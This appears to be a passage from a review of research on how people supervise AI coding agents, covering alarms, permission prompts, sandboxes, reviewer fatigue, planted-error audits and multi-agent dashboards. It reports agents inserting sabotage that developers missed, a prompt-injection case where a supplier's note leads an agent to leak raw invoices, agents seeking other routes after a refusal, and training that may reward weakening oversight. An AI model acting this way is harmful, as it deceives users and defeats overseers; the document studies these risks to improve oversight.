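Automatic checks can also fail unnoticed, as several did on the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied. Their findings suggest four questions to ask about any check. Does it measure the outcome that matters, or only something that usually accompanies it? Is there evidence that it ran? Do missing results stay visible? Could a wrong result immediately trigger something harmful? A good backup check might restore the backup to a spare machine every week, count the records, and alert somebody if the count is wrong or never arrives.

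Alarms also depend on people responding to them. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers missed sabotage that an agent had put in their code. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted malicious code, and some said they hadn't dwelt on the alerts. A serious alarm should therefore block the change until somebody has dealt with it. Less serious alarms should be rare because, as Bainbridge noted, a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators.

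### The cost of keeping to a person's pace

Bainbridge wanted machines to work at a pace people could follow, even if this was less efficient, so that an operator who disagreed with a decision could trace how the computer had reached it. Coding agents would have to work much more slowly to allow this. Long and colleagues cite measurements of agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while adults read about five. They also cite a blogger's estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute and that a focused person reads 20 to 40.

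Taking the middle of each range, a person needs about 57 minutes to read what an agent writes in ten. An agent that slowed down to match its reader would give up

1 − (30 ÷ 170) = 82%

of its writing speed. These figures are rough, but a company that uses agents to save time is unlikely to accept anything close to that.

The supervisor doesn't have to follow every line, however. In the online shop, the agent could write the delivery code at full speed but stop to ask whether the $50 minimum applies before or after discounts. Most designs that researchers have proposed or tested try to save the supervisor's attention for decisions like this.

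### Does supervising agents wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that the supervisor's attention needs protection because "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervisors must judge the agent's work while doing their own, and follow a fast stream of reasoning, commands and results. After many routine requests, they judge quickly and by habit, and find it hard to switch to careful analysis when a request needs it. Over time, they also lose the expertise that careful analysis requires, because the agent does the work that used to maintain it.

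Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop to Bainbridge's argument as it applies to agents. Companies often train models on people's reactions to their output. A tired supervisor may approve a plan because its summary sounds confident. If the company counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these will encourage more careless approvals, even if nobody intends this.

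The paper reports no experiment of its own. Its evidence that people check AI poorly includes the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. The paper also cites research in which people preferred AI models that agreed with them. Its evidence of lasting harm is weaker and includes a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, as well as personal accounts from a blog and Reddit. None of this shows that careless approvals have changed how a coding agent behaves, so the loop is still a hypothesis.

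A company could test for this loop by having independent reviewers check a sample of approved work, then seeing whether newer models get more approvals without doing better work. The loop should also be weaker in models that learn mainly from test results or from another AI's ratings. Mitchell and colleagues worry that AI ratings leave less room for people to correct a model, but such ratings would also keep careless human approvals out of its training.

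The paper's proposals fall into six groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Ask supervisors for their own view before showing them the agent's; ask what an approval assumes |
| Decision design | Set limits within which the agent can act alone; show related changes together; automate checks that need no judgement |
| Behavioural monitoring | Track whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same; plant known errors |
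| Training and exercises | Have people do some work without AI; teach them to notice when their attention is fading |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforce breaks; rotate people between tasks; share long watches |
| Role design | Choose reviewers who have the expertise, don't benefit from approving the work and aren't judged on volume |

Most of these measures come from earlier research. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several together, though they did not test the whole set. Breaks, rotations and audits are useful partly because they still work when the supervisor's judgement has got worse.

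They also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code may already have adapted by interrupting the agent instead of approving each step.

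Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but note that explanations can mislead and that no screen keeps a supervisor from being tired after a long session. They also dispute the view that well-aligned models will need no supervision. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that regulations and safety policies require oversight now, and that training on people's preferences may reward agents for weakening oversight. This last point depends on how strong the evidence for the feedback loop is.

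### Agreeing a plan and keeping changes small

If an agent presents a plan first, the supervisor can correct a misunderstanding before the agent builds on it. Reading a short plan takes much less time than reading the code. But a correct plan doesn't guarantee correct code, as the shop's delivery bug showed. A plan can also lead people to follow it without questioning it. One developer who used a planning tool in the study by Long and colleagues described "a tendency to just keep going forward" and reported inspecting the work less deeply.

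Small diffs give the supervisor less to understand at once, and the experienced developers that Huang and colleagues observed gave their agents only a step or two at a time. It is unclear how many more mistakes people catch this way. Small diffs also mean more interruptions, and each diff can look correct even when the combination is wrong. In the shop, one diff might move the discount calculation to the end of checkout, and the next might give free delivery when `total` is at least 50. Together, they would make the delivery rule check `total` before the discount is subtracted.

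Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the whole unit as one diff. For the shop, that unit would be everything that affects the price at checkout.

### Asking permission for consequences

Agents can also ask permission less often. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing whose agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because a change there could alter their permissions. They must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

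Rules like these are easy to understand, but the type of action is only a rough guide to the harm it can do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that their decisions also depended on the possible consequences and whether they could reverse them. The study suggests that permission requests should show whether the user can recover from the action.

Many approval requests don't show what the agent's action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission checks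 or chosen "don't ask again" for commands.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether more informative permission requests help. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so the user can't see the problem from the request alone.

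Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions. Hossain and colleagues don't report the volunteers' sensitivity (d′), so the last column gives a rough value calculated from their figures.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
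| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.4 |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.6 |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.8 |

People with more information were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but they were also more willing to refuse both. Most of the improvement came from the extra facts. After adjustment, the summary reduced harmful approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the summary may not have helped.

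The fuller screens took about twice as long as the short description, and people rated them much more demanding. The summary screen would add 28 minutes a day for somebody who handles 100 requests. The extra time could be worthwhile before sending files to an outsider, but not before running a familiar test.

The summary also depends on an automatic monitor that traces where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues found that the monitor caught 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions itself, the share of one agent's runs with harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Bainbridge similarly argued that if a control room computer can work out the correct values to display, it should be able to do the monitoring too. Any violation the monitor misses won't appear in the summary, which could give the supervisor false confidence.

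### Sandboxes and undo

A sandbox restricts an agent to the files and websites that somebody has allowed, which limits the damage it can do even when nobody is paying attention. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing Claude Code reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's internal tests. If each request takes 33 seconds to consider, that reduction would cut the time spent on 100 requests from 55 minutes to about nine.

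Someone still has to configure the sandbox correctly. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new ability needs its own settings. In a later article about containing agents, Anthropic says many of its most surprising security failures have occurred in this area. The limits also have to cover every route to a harmful result, since agents often look for another way after a user refuses a request.

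Designers can make more actions reversible. A system could keep an agent's deleted files in a folder for 30 days and hold its emails for ten minutes before sending them. Developers seem to want this kind of protection. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, in over half of the answers they wanted agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

Sandboxes and undo buttons don't detect mistakes. Neither would catch the delivery bug, and people who feel protected by them may check less.

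### Committing to a judgement first

A *cognitive forcing function* makes people think when they might otherwise accept a suggestion automatically. For example, a reviewer might have to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, so that the AI's answer doesn't influence it.

The best-known test of cognitive forcing is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants. According to the summary in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), forcing people to think reduced their overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. A company that chooses its tools by user ratings may therefore reject the ones that reduce overreliance most.

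Ghosh and colleagues then tested questions designed to force people to examine AI-written plans. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to look for unstated assumptions in the plan, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third had to do both. A fourth group had no questions.

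People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who answered the what-if question. But they did not do significantly better than people who were asked no questions, and in one adjusted analysis their odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high. The paper's conclusion that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than its results support. Participants rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, although it didn't detectably improve their accuracy either.

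It might help to ask code reviewers "What input could break this?" before they open the diff. Someone who answered "an order with a discount" would probably find the shop's bug. The question addresses the main weakness in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where people checked the code but didn't think of the right case. But it is untested on agents' code, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past such questions. If their deadlines stay the same, answering questions about easy changes also leaves reviewers less time for dangerous ones.

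### Planting errors to test reviewers

A team that plants known errors in an agent's work can measure how many its reviewers catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies developing the most advanced AI do this and measure the share of planted errors that neither AI monitors nor people find. AI monitors already do most of the checking at these companies, and less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. The paper also proposes measuring how long it takes to flag, review and repair a problem, because a good reviewer with a long queue may still be too late. No company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

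Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees. Reviewers might also start looking for the kinds of errors the company plants and neglect others.

Small tests are an unfair way to judge individual reviewers. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors on average has a 12% chance of catching six or fewer out of ten planted errors, while one who catches 60% has a 17% chance of catching eight or more. It makes more sense to combine the whole team's results and use them to decide which changes need a second reviewer. To keep planted errors from reaching customers, the team should record each one and have the release system reject any change that still contains it.

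### Several agents on one screen

Developers who run several agents at once have to remember what each is doing and notice when one gets stuck. Long and colleagues' tool, ParallelPilot, has a planning screen that shows which tasks depend on each other or would edit the same file. It also logs each agent's work, and a dashboard marks the agents that have finished or need an answer.

Sixteen developers from one company used it for a set of six small tasks. They did a similar set with ordinary tools, and had 20 minutes for each.

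| | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

With the tool, the developers completed 63% more tasks per minute and were much more aware of when agents needed them. The small differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant, so the tool didn't detectably help them step in.

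The developers also didn't have to review the code. If each task needed another five minutes of review, it would take about 7.2 minutes with ParallelPilot and 8.7 without it, so output would rise by 20% instead of 63%. A team that kept the full 63% by skipping the review would give up the best chance to catch mistakes.

Some developers felt that the tool distanced them from the work. One said they were "not thinking as hard", and another described giving up their internal representation of the work, which is similar to what Bainbridge called working storage. With their usual tools, they had to reconstruct what each agent was doing whenever they switched agents, which was tiresome but refreshed their memory.

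Bainbridge had suspected that a display that is very easy to read might teach an operator less about the process, because people remember information better when they have had to work out what it means. She thought it would be ironic if the easiest display were not the best one.

Long and colleagues suggest giving developers a quick route from the dashboard back to the code, and varying the amount of detail with the task. A green mark may be enough for a typo fix, but for a change to a database's structure, the dashboard could open the diff and the agent's reasons before letting the developer mark the task as done.
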